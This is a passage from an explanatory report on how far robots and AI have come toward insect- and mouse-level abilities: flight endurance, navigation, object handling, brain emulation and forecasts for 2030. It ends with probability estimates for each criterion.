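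Failures may not be independent either. If nearly all of them happen in storms, a machine could go weeks without one in good weather, so its chance of a perfect month would be better than the formula gives. Wear has the opposite effect, because a success rate measured on a new robot will be too high for an old one.

Proving such reliability would take far more testing than robots usually get. A robot that fails 14% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding in 20 trials out of 20. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails on no more than one trip in 1,000 would take about 3,000 successful trips in a row, which is 300 days of testing for a single robot making ten trips a day.

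## Which insect and mouse behaviours can robots perform today?

Robots can do some version of most things an insect or a mouse does, including flying, walking over rough ground, finding their way home, picking things up and digging. Most of these robots are much larger than the animals, and each can do only a few of these things. Insect-sized robots can do far less, mainly because they can't carry enough energy.

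### Flying and landing at insect size

Harvard's RoboBee, the best-known insect-sized flying robot, weighs a tenth of a gram, about as much as a honeybee, and has a wingspan of 3 centimetres. Ceramic strips flap its wings by bending when a voltage is applied, and a rough landing can crack the strips. According to Harvard SEAS's *RoboBee comes in for a landing*, air from the robot's own wings made it unstable near a surface, so the engineers used to switch it off just above the ground and hope that it landed upright. They have since given it long, jointed legs modelled on a crane fly's and a controller that slows it as it approaches. It can now land gently on a leaf, but it still depends on a tether for power and control.

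At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Kevin Chen's laboratory builds heavier flyers with soft artificial muscles, which survive collisions better. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that weighs 1.29 grams. Earlier robots of this size needed outside sensors, usually cameras around the room that tracked their position. This one carries a motion sensor, a downward-pointing rangefinder, a sensor that measures how fast the ground slides past, and a small computer. Using these, it hovered for 10 seconds with a typical sideways error of about 2 centimetres. Discover Magazine's *Bumblebee-Sized Robot Uses Its Own "Brain" to Fly* reports that the robot flew better with quick, rough estimates of its position than with slower, more accurate ones.

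The researchers also flew the robot three times outside the tracking cameras' range, among plants and other obstacles. On one flight it travelled 1.2 metres in 30 seconds, rose over a curved obstacle and landed on a sunflower. A person steered it with a joystick, a desktop computer did the calculations, and a wire supplied the power. The robot kept itself steady, but a foraging bee also has to find the flower and choose the route. Hsiao and colleagues think a route planner could run on the robot's own computer, because flight control uses only a quarter of one of its two processor cores.

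### Why small flyers run out of power

A flying robot's endurance depends on how much of its weight is battery, how much energy the battery holds and how quickly the robot uses it:

flight time = (battery's share of the weight × energy per gram of battery) / power per gram of robot

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system*, describe the FVW-Fly, which weighs 984 milligrams. Its battery weighs 350 milligrams and holds about 133 joules, or 380 joules per gram. The robot needs 0.4 watts to take off, which is 0.41 watts per gram. The formula gives

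(0.36 × 380) / 0.41 ≈ 330 seconds

The battery lasted 280 seconds at that rate on a test bench, and the robot flew for just over 240 seconds. Lu and colleagues say that no flapping-wing robot weighing under a gram had previously sustained stable flight without a tether.

The FVW-Fly has no steering, which saves weight. All its wings receive the same electrical signal, so it can control its height but not its direction. A lightweight cylinder on a 7-centimetre arm catches the air and rights the robot after a knock. The robot takes commands over Bluetooth, has climbed above 10 metres and has taken off outdoors. When it also uses its sensor to hold a set height, its power use rises to 0.63 watts and its estimated flight time falls to about 125 seconds.

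MIT's robot uses about 1.7 watts per gram, four times as much. With the same share of its weight in batteries, it would fly for about 80 seconds, not counting losses in the electronics, but it can't yet carry those batteries. Its wings can lift about 2.4 grams, and accurate flight requires lift of at least 1.3 times the robot's weight, so the robot can weigh at most about 1.85 grams. That leaves about 0.55 grams for a battery and its electronics, which Hsiao and colleagues expect to weigh 1 to 1.5 grams. They estimate the robot would have to be 15–35% larger to carry them.

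Supplying power through a wire removes the energy limit, so researchers can test how long the wings last. In January 2025, an earlier MIT model hovered for about 17 minutes on wired power. Chen told MIT News that this was 100 times longer than anyone else in the field had managed.

Engineers have also tried powering flying robots wirelessly, but none of the following methods would keep one flying across a meadow. One solar-powered RoboBee needs light more than three times as intense as sunlight, according to The Scientist's *Image of the Day*. The University of Washington's RoboFly runs on a laser beam, but MIT Technology Review's *Insect-size robots are breaking their tethers* reports that the laser must be within about two metres. SciTechDaily describes a flying robot from the University of California, Berkeley, that uses magnetic propulsion.

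Larger flyers can use ordinary motors and batteries. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) describes AirPulse, which carries its own battery and the electronics that keep it steady. It weighs as much as about 260 honeybees and has a 60-centimetre wingspan. Larger flyers can still drain their batteries quickly. The robot in *Analysis and Testing of a Flyable Micro Flapping-Wing Rotor* weighs 27.8 grams and needs 13.9 watts to take off, or 0.5 watts per gram. At that rate, its battery would last less than two and a half minutes.

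A flying honeybee uses roughly 0.4 to 0.5 watts per gram, about the same as the FVW-Fly. Its main advantage is that sugar holds about 17,000 joules per gram, around 45 times as much as the robot's battery, so 10 milligrams can keep the bee flying for about an hour. The specimen insect test described earlier places flowers up to a kilometre from the hive. To reach the farthest flowers and return in 240 seconds, a robot would have to average more than 8 metres a second, without time to land. Better batteries or lighter electronics would help, but matching a bee's endurance would take a very large improvement.

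### Finding the way home

Insects find their way home by combining two methods, and robots can copy both. The first is **path integration**, which means keeping a running total of every movement since leaving home. After each short step of length d in direction ψ, the animal or robot updates its estimated position:

x ← x + d cos ψ

y ← y + d sin ψ

If a robot is x metres east and y metres north of home, home is in the direction (−x, −y). A robot that has flown 30 metres east and 40 metres north can calculate that home is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west, even if it has never flown that way before.

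Many flying robots measure the distance they travel, d, using optic flow, the speed at which the view slides past. If the ground 5 metres below appears to move at 0.4 radians a second, the robot is travelling at 5 × 0.4 = 2 metres a second. Errors add up, especially errors in direction. A steady error of 5 degrees puts a robot almost 9 metres off course after 100 metres.

The second method, **view memory**, corrects these errors near home by comparing what the animal sees with what it saw before. Some robots store pictures along a route and use them to retrace it. This works well among trees, but the return journey is as long as the outward one. Honeybees usually fly back in a nearly straight line. They first make short learning flights around the hive, and *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* says that one such flight may be enough for a fairly direct return from a later trip.

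At Delft University of Technology, Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, built a similar system called Bee-Nav for a small drone:

1. The drone makes a learning flight near home, taking pictures in all directions and using path integration to label each one with the direction and distance home.
2. A small neural network learns to predict those labels from the pictures.
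3. The drone flies away to do its job, then returns in a straight line by path integration.
4. When it thinks it has arrived, the network takes over and guides it the rest of the way.

The network doesn't have to be very accurate, because any short step less than 90 degrees off the true direction still brings the drone closer. In simulations based on the real drone's errors, 99% of return flights ended in a circle covering 3.84% of the total flight area. The drone therefore only has to learn the area within about a fifth of its range.

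In a 10-metre-square indoor arena, the drone came within half a metre of home on all 48 flights. It also succeeded every time on longer trips of 30 to 110 metres. The hardest tests were at an outdoor site of 400 by 500 metres, where it got home in 80% of trials in light wind and 50% in strong wind. Sun glare and camera tilt caused many of the failures. The researchers had placed objects on the ground as landmarks because the site was so open.

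These are the best results described here for an insect-like skill outdoors. The network used for the outdoor trips takes up 42 kilobytes and runs on a cheap computer carried by the drone, while detailed maps can take hundreds of megabytes. But the researchers trained that network on a laptop after the learning flight, and the drone can't yet recognise its home or land on a charger. It got home on 70% of its outdoor trips overall. At that rate, it would have less than a 3% chance of completing 10 trips in a row, the number a honeybee might make in a day.

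Lochner, Honerkamp and Valada (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning as a Robotics-Inspired Framework for Insect Navigation*, wrote that no artificial system matched insects at learning to navigate from little training or at coping with new situations. Bee-Nav narrows the training gap because it needs only one learning flight. However, it can find its way back to only one home and can't yet take shortcuts between other places it has visited.

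Opteran, the insect-inspired navigation company, grew out of research at the University of Sheffield. In a 2022 announcement from the university, the company claimed "significant advances" in steadying a robot's view, avoiding moving obstacles, navigating and making decisions. James Marshall, its chief scientific officer and a professor at Sheffield, said he was confident that it would deliver a complete autonomy system that year. The announcement gave no trial counts or success rates, so its claims can't be compared with the Delft results. The two groups are also not fully independent, because Marshall and the leader of the Delft laboratory wrote the paper the announcement promoted.

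### Walking, avoiding obstacles and searching

Dog-sized robots walk well outdoors. The Go2 that Wu and colleagues tested on sand and ice weighs about 15 kilograms and carries its own battery.

Rough ground is harder for a smaller robot, since a stone that the Go2 can step over may block a mouse-sized one. SQuRo, a robot rat from the Beijing Institute of Technology, weighs about 220 grams. In laboratory tests published in 2022, it climbed over a 3-centimetre obstacle and squeezed through a passage 9 centimetres wide. It would be slightly too heavy for the specimen mouse test and much too wide for the 4-centimetre gap. Harvard's HAMR-F, a walking robot the size of a large insect, weighs about 2.8 grams and runs on a battery, but its published runs were on flat surfaces.

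Drones can avoid obstacles in real woodland. In 2022 researchers at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest. Each had its own camera and computer, and the drones shared their planned paths so that they didn't collide. MIT's insect-sized robot can rise over something beneath it but can't detect a stem in front of it, because its rangefinder points straight down.

Larger drones can also search. In 2021 researchers in Linz, Austria, tested one that looks for people under forest cover with a heat-sensing camera and analyses the pictures on board. It found 38 of 42 people in 17 outdoor experiments. Searching rubble at ground level is harder for a small robot, because a robot the size of a cockroach still lacks the insect's legs, balance and energy. Hsiao and colleagues mention that rescuers used living cockroaches fitted with infrared cameras after the 2025 earthquake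 in Myanmar.

### Handling objects, building and feeding

Much of the recent progress in handling objects has come from **robot foundation models**, large neural networks trained on recordings of many robots doing many tasks. Training usually starts from a model already trained on internet text and pictures. The network takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the plates in the sink", and outputs the robot's next movements.

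Physical Intelligence, the company that makes π0.5, reported in 2025 that a wheeled robot with two arms used the model to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Later that year, the company said a robot running a newer model had made espresso for more than 12 hours. These are the company's own claims. In the tests on soft objects described earlier, π0.5 had a 60% success rate on real robots. MIT Technology Review has reported that the startup Tau Robotics sends humanoid robots to clean homes in San Francisco, but that the robots still need a lot of human guidance.

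A mouse needs similar skills to carry nest material or open a seed, but its paws are a few millimetres wide. Insect-sized robots have barely started to handle objects. MIT's robot landed on a sunflower but didn't collect any pollen.

The most impressive outdoor robot builder is a 12-tonne autonomous excavator, which researchers at ETH Zurich used in 2023 to build a stone wall 65 metres long. It scanned boulders and pieces of demolished buildings, worked out where each would fit and set them in place. Like an animal building a nest, it had to work with irregular materials. Harvard's much smaller TERMES robots, inspired by termites, built structures in 2014 without a central plan for who did what, but they worked indoors with blocks made for them.

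Engineers have made little progress on robots that find their own energy. Robot vacuum cleaners return to a dock to recharge, but the dock stays in a known place. The robot that has come closest to feeding itself is EcoBot-III, which researchers in Bristol demonstrated in 2010. It used bacteria to digest organic waste and produce electricity, and powered itself for about a week. It moved very slowly along a laboratory track, and the researchers provided its food.

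### Escape, social behaviour and learning on the spot

The MIT flyers can turn as sharply as an escaping insect. According to 24tv.ua's *Найгірша серія "Чорного дзеркала" наближається*, a Ukrainian news report, one did ten somersaults in 11 seconds. But the robot was following a planned path and didn't have to detect a threat. In 2020, a larger drone at the University of Zurich used a fast camera to detect balls flying towards it and dodged them, indoors and outdoors. Dodging a ball is comparable to only the first fraction of a second of a mouse's escape, which also involves recognising a predator, running to cover and staying there until it is safe.

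The bamboo-forest drones coordinated with each other by radio. Robots have also communicated with real animals. In 1989 researchers put a mechanical bee in a hive and made it perform the waggle dance. Bees that followed the dance flew mostly in the direction it indicated. This tested a real signal outdoors, but people had chosen the direction, and the mechanical bee couldn't have found the food itself. In 2024 a Beijing group reported that a wheeled robot rat could calm or stress live rats in a laboratory by how it touched them.

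Robots rarely learn a new task on the spot. Bee-Nav comes close, but only for learning a place. In 16 of its 48 indoor flights, the drone used a network trained on board during the learning flight, and it got home every time. In 2022 a four-legged robot at the University of California, Berkeley, learned to walk in about 20 minutes on real ground, including outdoors, with no practice in simulation.

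For other skills, robots usually need far more help. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one of its robot models could learn a new task from 50 to 100 demonstrations. That is few for the field, but a person has to perform all the demonstrations and then retrain the model on them. A mouse can learn a labyrinth after about ten rewards, without any demonstrations.

### Do robots need large transformers?

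Most robot foundation models use the **transformer**, the type of neural network behind large language models. Its main component, attention, learns which parts of the input matter for the next output. Marshall and Barron argue that this is the wrong basis for robot autonomy. Their argument has several parts:

- **Data.** A transformer starts with almost no built-in structure, so it has to learn nearly everything from examples. Marshall and Barron expect each further improvement to need exponentially more data, and robot data is much more expensive to collect than text.
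- **Computing.** The language models they discuss have 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, while they estimate that a bee's brain has fewer than half a billion synapses. They doubt that chips will improve fast enough to make up the difference, because the models keep growing too.
- **Errors.** Language models sometimes make things up. A robot that does this could hurt someone, so people would have to supervise it, which defeats much of the purpose.
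- **Understanding.** They think a transformer only picks the most likely response, without any model of how the world works. On this view, its behaviour is a "facsimile" of autonomy.

Marshall and Barron propose instead copying the structure of insect brains, whose specialised parts each take advantage of some regularity in the world. In bees, for example, one group of neurons acts as a compass. Activity moves around a ring as the bee turns, and cues such as polarised light keep it accurate. Because this compass is built in, it needs no training data. They conclude that researchers should reconsider the "bitter lesson", Sutton's view that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

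Marshall and Barron both have ties to Opteran, which would benefit if they were right. According to one version of the essay, Marshall is a founder and shareholder of the company, and Barron is an unpaid member of its academic advisory board. In the version they posted on the publishing site Qeios in December 2024, they declare no competing interests. These ties are a good reason to give more weight to test results than to the two men's predictions, though they don't make the argument wrong.

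Bee-Nav supports the part of the argument about computing requirements. Its outdoor network is roughly 200,000 times smaller than the smallest of those language models would be at one byte per parameter, and it works because the designers divided the job the way a bee does. But the network is ordinary and trained by standard methods, and one version uses attention. Ou and colleagues also tried a network modelled on the mushroom bodies, but it did worse, so copying the bee's general strategy has helped more so far than copying its neurons.

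Robots that aren't based on insect brains have their strongest results in handling objects. No robot based on an insect's brain has tidied an unfamiliar kitchen, and it is hard to see how copying a bee's brain would help a robot fold a T-shirt. Computing demands have also become less of a problem for some tasks. In 2025 Google DeepMind released a robot model that runs on the robot itself, without a network connection.

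Marshall and Barron's point about understanding is weaker. Researchers found that a transformer trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello kept an internal record of the board, so such networks can form at least simple models of what they are predicting. Marshall and Barron also object that a transformer can't explain its mistakes, but bees can't explain theirs either.

Insect-inspired designs are better suited to robots that can carry only a few grams, so the weight limit favours Marshall and Barron's approach for insect-level AI. Large models are better at tasks with many kinds of object. They may be more useful for a mouse-sized robot, which would have to handle a wide range of objects and could carry a much better computer.

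### What robots have shown so far

The table covers robots of any size. "Outdoors" includes homes the robot had not seen before, since house mice live in homes. "Prepared setting" means a laboratory or a place people had arranged for the robot.

| Function | Insect | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Flight and landing | Outdoors | Does not apply |
| Walking over rough ground | Outdoors | Outdoors |
| Learning the way home | Outdoors | Outdoors |
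| Obstacle avoidance | Outdoors | Outdoors |
| Search | Outdoors | Outdoors |
| Handling objects | Prepared setting | Outdoors |
| Digging or nest building | Prepared setting | Outdoors, by an excavator |
| Escape | Outdoors, from a thrown ball | Not shown |
| Social coordination | Outdoors | Prepared setting |
| Feeding or recharging | Prepared setting | Prepared setting |
| Learning a new task on the spot | Prepared setting | Outdoors, for walking |

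The table leaves out grooming, courtship and care of young, which engineers have had little reason to build into robots. It also counts a function as shown even if one did it only once or in a very limited form.

Weight limits would exclude most of the entries. The robots described here that weigh less than the specimen insect test's 10-gram limit have flown, landed, walked on flat surfaces and risen over an obstacle, nearly always in a laboratory. The mouse test's 200-gram limit would allow small drones but exclude the Go2, the excavator and the robots that tidy kitchens.

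Some larger machines combine several functions. Four-legged inspection robots, such as Boston Dynamics' Spot, walk around industrial sites, avoid obstacles, follow learned routes and return to a dock to recharge. A household robot running a foundation model can find objects, pick them up and put them away. Neither digs a burrow, flees from a predator or finds its own energy.

Insect-sized robots combine far fewer abilities. The FVW-Fly carries its own battery but can't steer, while MIT's robot can steer but gets its power through a wire. Harvard's engineers have built RoboBees that land on water, cling to surfaces with static electricity or fly on solar power, but *RoboBee Lands Softly with New Legs* (Science Connected Magazine, 2026) describes these as separate versions.

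## Will either level be reached by around 2030?

A machine is very unlikely to match the whole repertoire of a bee or a mouse in the real world by the end of 2030, although single chips already meet the compute criterion for both animals on the central estimates, and programs have matched both on particular tasks. Hardly anyone has published a dated forecast of a full match, so any estimate has to rest on arguments and on forecasts of related developments, such as emulated brains and human-level AI.

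### The few direct forecasts

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, who built the walking robot Genghis, published tables of dated predictions. He predicted that an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, for which no day simply repeats another, would come no earlier than 2030. A robot that seems "as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog" would come no earlier than 2048. Both dates are lower limits, so a mouse-level system that arrived in 2045 would fit the first prediction. His standard for a mouse is also less demanding than the repertoire criterion, since a program could keep learning all its life without building a nest. Brooks has since dropped the tables from his yearly updates, partly because few dated events remained and partly because many things had gone in directions nobody expected (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

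Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for twelve years, often compares AI with animals but doesn't give dates for matching them. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes him telling a summit that "we can't even reproduce cat intelligence or rat intelligence". He based this judgement on planning, saying that any house cat can plan very complex actions, but offered no test that would show when a machine had matched a rat.

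Forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold have questions about human-level AI and about uploading brains. A robot that managed to live like a mouse would not be enough to resolve either kind of question "yes".

### Dates for copying a brain

Most published dates for reaching mouse level concern brain emulation. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems, the company behind the "uploaded" fly, plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years (by about March 2028). Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading?* describes the same target as simulating a mouse's entire connectome and calls the timeline ambitious "to put it mildly".

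No such connectome exists. Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* (2025) describes nine years of work on one cubic millimetre, although that time included developing the methods. The US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Eon could meet its date by guessing the missing connections, as the team behind the simulated mouse cortex did, but the result would not be an emulation in the strict sense.

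Max Schons, a physician who led a long report on the subject, gives later dates in *Building Brains on a Computer*. He expects an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks the first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, though it could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer.

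| Forecaster | What would exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 |
| Brooks | Robot that seems as intelligent as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |
| Eon Systems | Emulated mouse brain | About March 2028 |
| Schons | Accurate emulation of a fly-sized brain | 2029–2034 |
| Schons | First convincing mouse emulation | 2030s, or up to ten years later |

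*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), which Schons led, says that faithful models of fly, bee and small fish brains are plausible "potentially within the decade", which could mean by 2030 or within ten years. The report comes from the same project, so it is not an independent opinion.

Schons's dates depend mainly on data. He estimates that running the simplest model of a mouse brain would take about 20 graphics chips, which many laboratories could afford. But having people check a computer's tracing of rodent neurons costs about $1,000 per neuron, or $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. To map a mouse brain for around $1 billion, the total cost has to fall to about $10 per neuron. Google's PATHFINDER software reduces human checking about 80-fold, which would cut the cost of checking to roughly $12.50 per neuron if the saving holds across a whole brain.

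Recording the neurons' activity is further behind. By Schons's figures, recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion readings a second. The best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 700 times too few readings. Nobody has even recorded all of the roughly 300 neurons in a nematode worm, because the worm moves too much. Schons hopes that researchers will learn to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, but he calls this speculative.

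An emulation that matches recorded brain activity might still not behave like the animal. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* recommends testing emulations on embodied behaviour as well as neural activity, which would at least show what the simulated animal could do.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

Dates for human-level AI are much easier to find, but they help predict mouse-level AI only if machines have to reach mouse level first. LeCun believes something close to this. In The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI clearly not in the next five years*, he said that dog-like or cat-like intelligence would come before human-level intelligence. But if Karpathy is right that developers are building "ghosts" and not animals, a system could do most office work before any robot could survive in the wild as a mouse does.

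LeCun is well known for arguing that language models can't reach the level of a cat, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He wants machines to plan with learned world models instead. Brown University (2026) reports him saying that these world models will have to learn from noisy data such as video and audio, and that the idea of language models reaching human-level intelligence is "complete BS".

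His new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build them. FutureSearch's median forecast for the company's first public release is May 2028, and it gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028. It adds that LeCun has suggested there may be no product for about five years. If mouse-level planning depends on this line of research, 2030 is early even by his own estimate.

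### Cannell's argument from computing power

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, made one of the fullest arguments that machines are already at animal level. In 2022 he proposed that a well-designed network's ability, whether the network is living or artificial, is roughly proportional to the computation it performs while learning:

P = C × T

Cannell's measure, P, is the computation in each cycle (C) multiplied by the number of cycles (T). For an animal, this is the speed of its brain multiplied by the length of its life. Cannell suspected that most people would rank the early Atari-playing DQN near a honeybee or a lizard. He put VPT, an OpenAI program that learned Minecraft largely from videos of people playing, between a cat and a raven. He extended the trend and estimated about a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032.

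We can try the formula on the central estimates used earlier. A bee's brain performs about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in six weeks, and a mouse's performs about 8 × 10¹⁹ in two years. VPT's training took more than 10²² FLOP, equivalent to over 100 mouse lifetimes. Training the image classifier ResNet-152 took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, equivalent to 200 bee lifetimes, but it can only label pictures.

Cannell's answer is that the formula applies only to flexible, efficient designs, and that computation limits ability but does not guarantee it. He also accepts that AGI may need new algorithms, though he thinks ideas are easy to come by and hardware is the real constraint. That was a fair reading of the previous ten years, but it is less convincing for animals. Researchers have for years had as much computation as a mouse's brain performs in its lifetime, and nobody has found an algorithm that uses it to match a mouse's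 abilities.

People who replied to Cannell mostly objected that animals are more flexible than his examples. One said a cat can learn commands and tricks from a patient trainer, while VPT could not. Cannell replied that VPT had also learned from rewards, and that even a cat wired directly into Minecraft could not learn the long chain of steps needed to craft diamond tools. He thought VPT's method could probably master a cat simulator.

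An organiser of a Minecraft AI competition doubted this, because most simulators are far less varied than the real world and VPT might have memorised common human strategies. Cannell withdrew a claim that VPT played as well as expert humans. Another commenter proposed a vision test that would account for the flexibility of real animals. Nobody in the exchange had run such a test, but the commenter was 80% confident that AI would not beat a cat or a raven on it.

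Cannell's claim was about capability and economic value, so he could be right even if nobody builds an artificial animal soon. He said that a direct model of a honeybee's brain might well come after AGI, because nobody has much reason to pay for one.

### Other reasons to expect it by 2030

Robot learning has improved quickly. A robot that could tidy unfamiliar kitchens would have been a remarkable laboratory result in 2021, and companies have since demonstrated several. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of transformative AI the bee study tested, expects AI to gain physical skills in the way it gained language skills. Developers automated coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time by training one kind of model on very broad data, and she thinks they will keep broadening the data.

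The comparison is reasonable, but language models learned from text on the internet, and there is no equally large store of robot experience. The recordings that companies are now paying for also show jobs that people want done, such as handling dishes and boxes. A robot trained on them might become very good at those jobs without learning anything about how to hide from predators, as a mouse does.

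AI systems may also speed up the research. They can already write simulation code, and better ones might design motors or discover learning methods that people have missed. This is probably the best reason not to put the chance of success near zero. Schons expects AI to help a great deal with some parts of the work, but doubts that the gains will multiply through a process with dozens of sequential steps. Much of brain mapping involves physically handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done.

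Robot development has a similar limit. If building and testing a new body takes three months, a team has time for about 17 versions before the end of 2030. Some reliability tests would be quick, since a hundred robots could make 3,000 foraging trips in three days, but finding out which parts fail after a month in wet grass would still take a month.

Investors are spending heavily too, but little of the money is for artificial animals. AMI Labs hopes to build planning systems, and the humanoid robot companies hope to sell their robots' labour. Their work could produce much of what an artificial mouse would need, such as touch sensors and controllers that recover from mistakes. Someone would still have to fit these parts into a small body and train it to live outdoors.

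### Do bodies or brains hold robots back?

Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate on "self-sufficient AI", which is a much harder goal than an artificial mouse. Self-sufficient AI systems would have enough mines, factories and robots to keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks such systems are more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives them less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

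Cotra thinks poor control limits today's humanoid robots more than poor bodies do, as she believes it did for self-driving cars. Lee gives two reasons to think the bodies are the problem. Human hands have a huge number of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Robots also wear out. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

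Clara Collier, who interviewed them, added an argument she attributed to Brooks, that robots lack the sensors even to collect the right training data for skilled hands. She also gave the usual reply that engineers can use different sensors from ours, just as self-driving cars use lidar to make up for cameras weaker than our eyes.

We can separate the two explanations by looking at simulated animals. A simulated fly never runs down its battery or breaks a wing, and its designers can give it whatever senses they like. If bodies were the only problem, simulated animals would by now do most of what real ones do, but they still do only a small part of it. On this evidence, Cotra is right that control is a serious obstacle.

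We can do the reverse by letting a person operate the robot. If a skilled operator can't make it do something, the limit is probably in the body or the controls. No operator could fly MIT's insect-sized robot across a meadow, because it gets its power through a wire. The FVW-Fly carries its own battery but would have to fly about 15 times longer to match the hour a honeybee can fly. Even if batteries held 10% more energy per gram every year, they would hold less than 50% more after four years. Lee similarly argues that although aeroplanes surpass birds in some respects, nobody is close to building an artificial bird that uses as little energy as a real one and can land on a branch.

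The difficulty of building a robot bee's body is enough to make success by 2030 unlikely. The 10-gram limit in the specimen test makes flight easier, but cameras, a computer and a tool for shaping wax would soon use up the extra weight. A mouse-sized robot could carry a useful battery and a good small computer. Control is probably a bigger obstacle for the mouse, although its paws would have to be far smaller than any skilled robot hand.

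### Reasons to doubt it

LeCun's criticism that current methods lack something animals have is strongest for learning from experience. Large language models can pick up a new pattern from a few examples, but robots still usually need dozens of demonstrations and a round of retraining to learn a physical skill, and an outdoor robot gets neither.

Another problem is the long list of rare behaviours. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of cases correctly, and that the time needed to reach 99.99% proved very hard to predict, although extrapolating had seemed possible. Driving is one job on mapped roads, and an artificial mouse would need that kind of reliability at dozens of jobs. Waymo did eventually get there, so its history doesn't show that rare cases are unsolvable, but with four years left, a delay would be enough to push mouse-level AI past 2030.

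Social behaviour may be the hardest part of the list. A commenter on *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* had tried to work out what happens in a mouse's brain when it meets other mice, and reported feeling nearly hopeless about it. An engineer could copy the behaviour without understanding the brain, but would still need to know what the behaviour is, which is difficult because mice signal partly by smell and by calls too high for people to hear.

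Hardly anyone wants to buy a complete artificial mouse. Lee argues that factories will usually prefer a cheap, specialised robot that does most of a job, with a person doing the rest. Likewise, a customer who wanted pipes inspected would buy a robot built for that, and would not pay extra for mouse behaviours the job doesn't need, such as grooming. Brain emulation has the same commercial weakness. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work.

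Weak demand would matter less if capable AI made the work cheap by doing most of the engineering. Scientists want model animals, and a university laboratory might then build an artificial mouse. But the AI would have to arrive well before 2030 to leave time to build and test the robot.

### Twenty behaviours at 90% each

Suppose a forecaster thinks a machine has a 90% chance of mastering each of 20 behaviours by 2030. That sounds promising. If the behaviours are independent, the chance that it masters all of them is

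0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If a single breakthrough would deliver all 20 behaviours or none, the chance is 90%. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so a forecaster also has to decide how much the behaviours depend on the same things.

A more realistic case lies in between. Imagine a 50% chance that someone finds a general method for controlling robots. With the method, each behaviour has a 99% chance, and without it each has an 81% chance, which still averages 90%. If the behaviours are otherwise independent, the chance of mastering all 20 is

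0.5 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.5 × 0.81²⁰ ≈ 42%

The answer is closer to 90% if the behaviours mostly share obstacles, and closer to 12% if most obstacles affect only one behaviour. Some are shared. A much better battery would help a robot bee with foraging, navigation and escape, and a better learning method might help with nearly everything. But shaping wax and feeding larvae need different tools, and progress on one would do little for the other.

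Language models provide the best evidence that AI systems gain different skills at around the same time. Robots have been more uneven. Those that Jin and colleagues tested were much better at stacking bowls than at using a hammer. For physical behaviours, the right figure is therefore probably some way below the 90% end of the range.

The chance of passing also depends on how strict the test is. The specimen insect test requires high scores on only 18 of the 20 behaviours. If a machine had an independent 90% chance of a high score on each behaviour, it would pass about 68% of the time, provided it also did passably on the others.

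All of this assumes a 90% chance of mastering each behaviour, which is far too high for a bee's behaviours. The chance of mastering the whole list can't be higher than the chance of mastering its hardest item. If a robot has a 5% chance of learning to build comb by 2030, it has at most a 5% chance of mastering all 20 behaviours by then.

### A forecast for each criterion

The percentages below are rough judgements, and someone who expects AI to transform research by 2028 could reasonably choose higher ones. "Simulation" means that one simulated animal matches the real one in nearly all its behaviour, including how it behaves towards others of its kind.

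| Criterion, by the end of 2030 | Insect | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Already met on central estimates | Already met on central estimates |
| Single task | Already met on some tasks | Already met on some tasks |
| Simulation | 10% for a fruit fly, 5% for a honeybee | 5% |
| Repertoire | 1% for a honeybee | 2% |

The compute row could still change, even with the same machines, if we learn that neurons must be imitated in much more detail. The single-task row will gain more tasks, but its answer is already "yes".

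Schons's range for a fly emulation starts in 2029, so roughly a third of it falls before 2031. The 10% figure is lower than a third because he was describing a well-funded project, and because an accurate brain model would still need a body and an environment to show courtship or escape. An engineered simulation could also reach insect level without copying a brain, but no one seems to be trying to cover the full list.

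The mouse's 2% comes from three guesses. There might be a 20% chance that someone develops good enough control methods in time, a 30% chance that a suitable 200-gram body then exists, and a 40% chance that the combination survives a month outdoors:

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 2.4%

Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. Multiplying the figures without that assumption would give too low a result, because an AI that could solve the control problem would probably also help to design the body. The specimen question is less likely to resolve "yes", perhaps 1%, because someone would also have to pay for the test.

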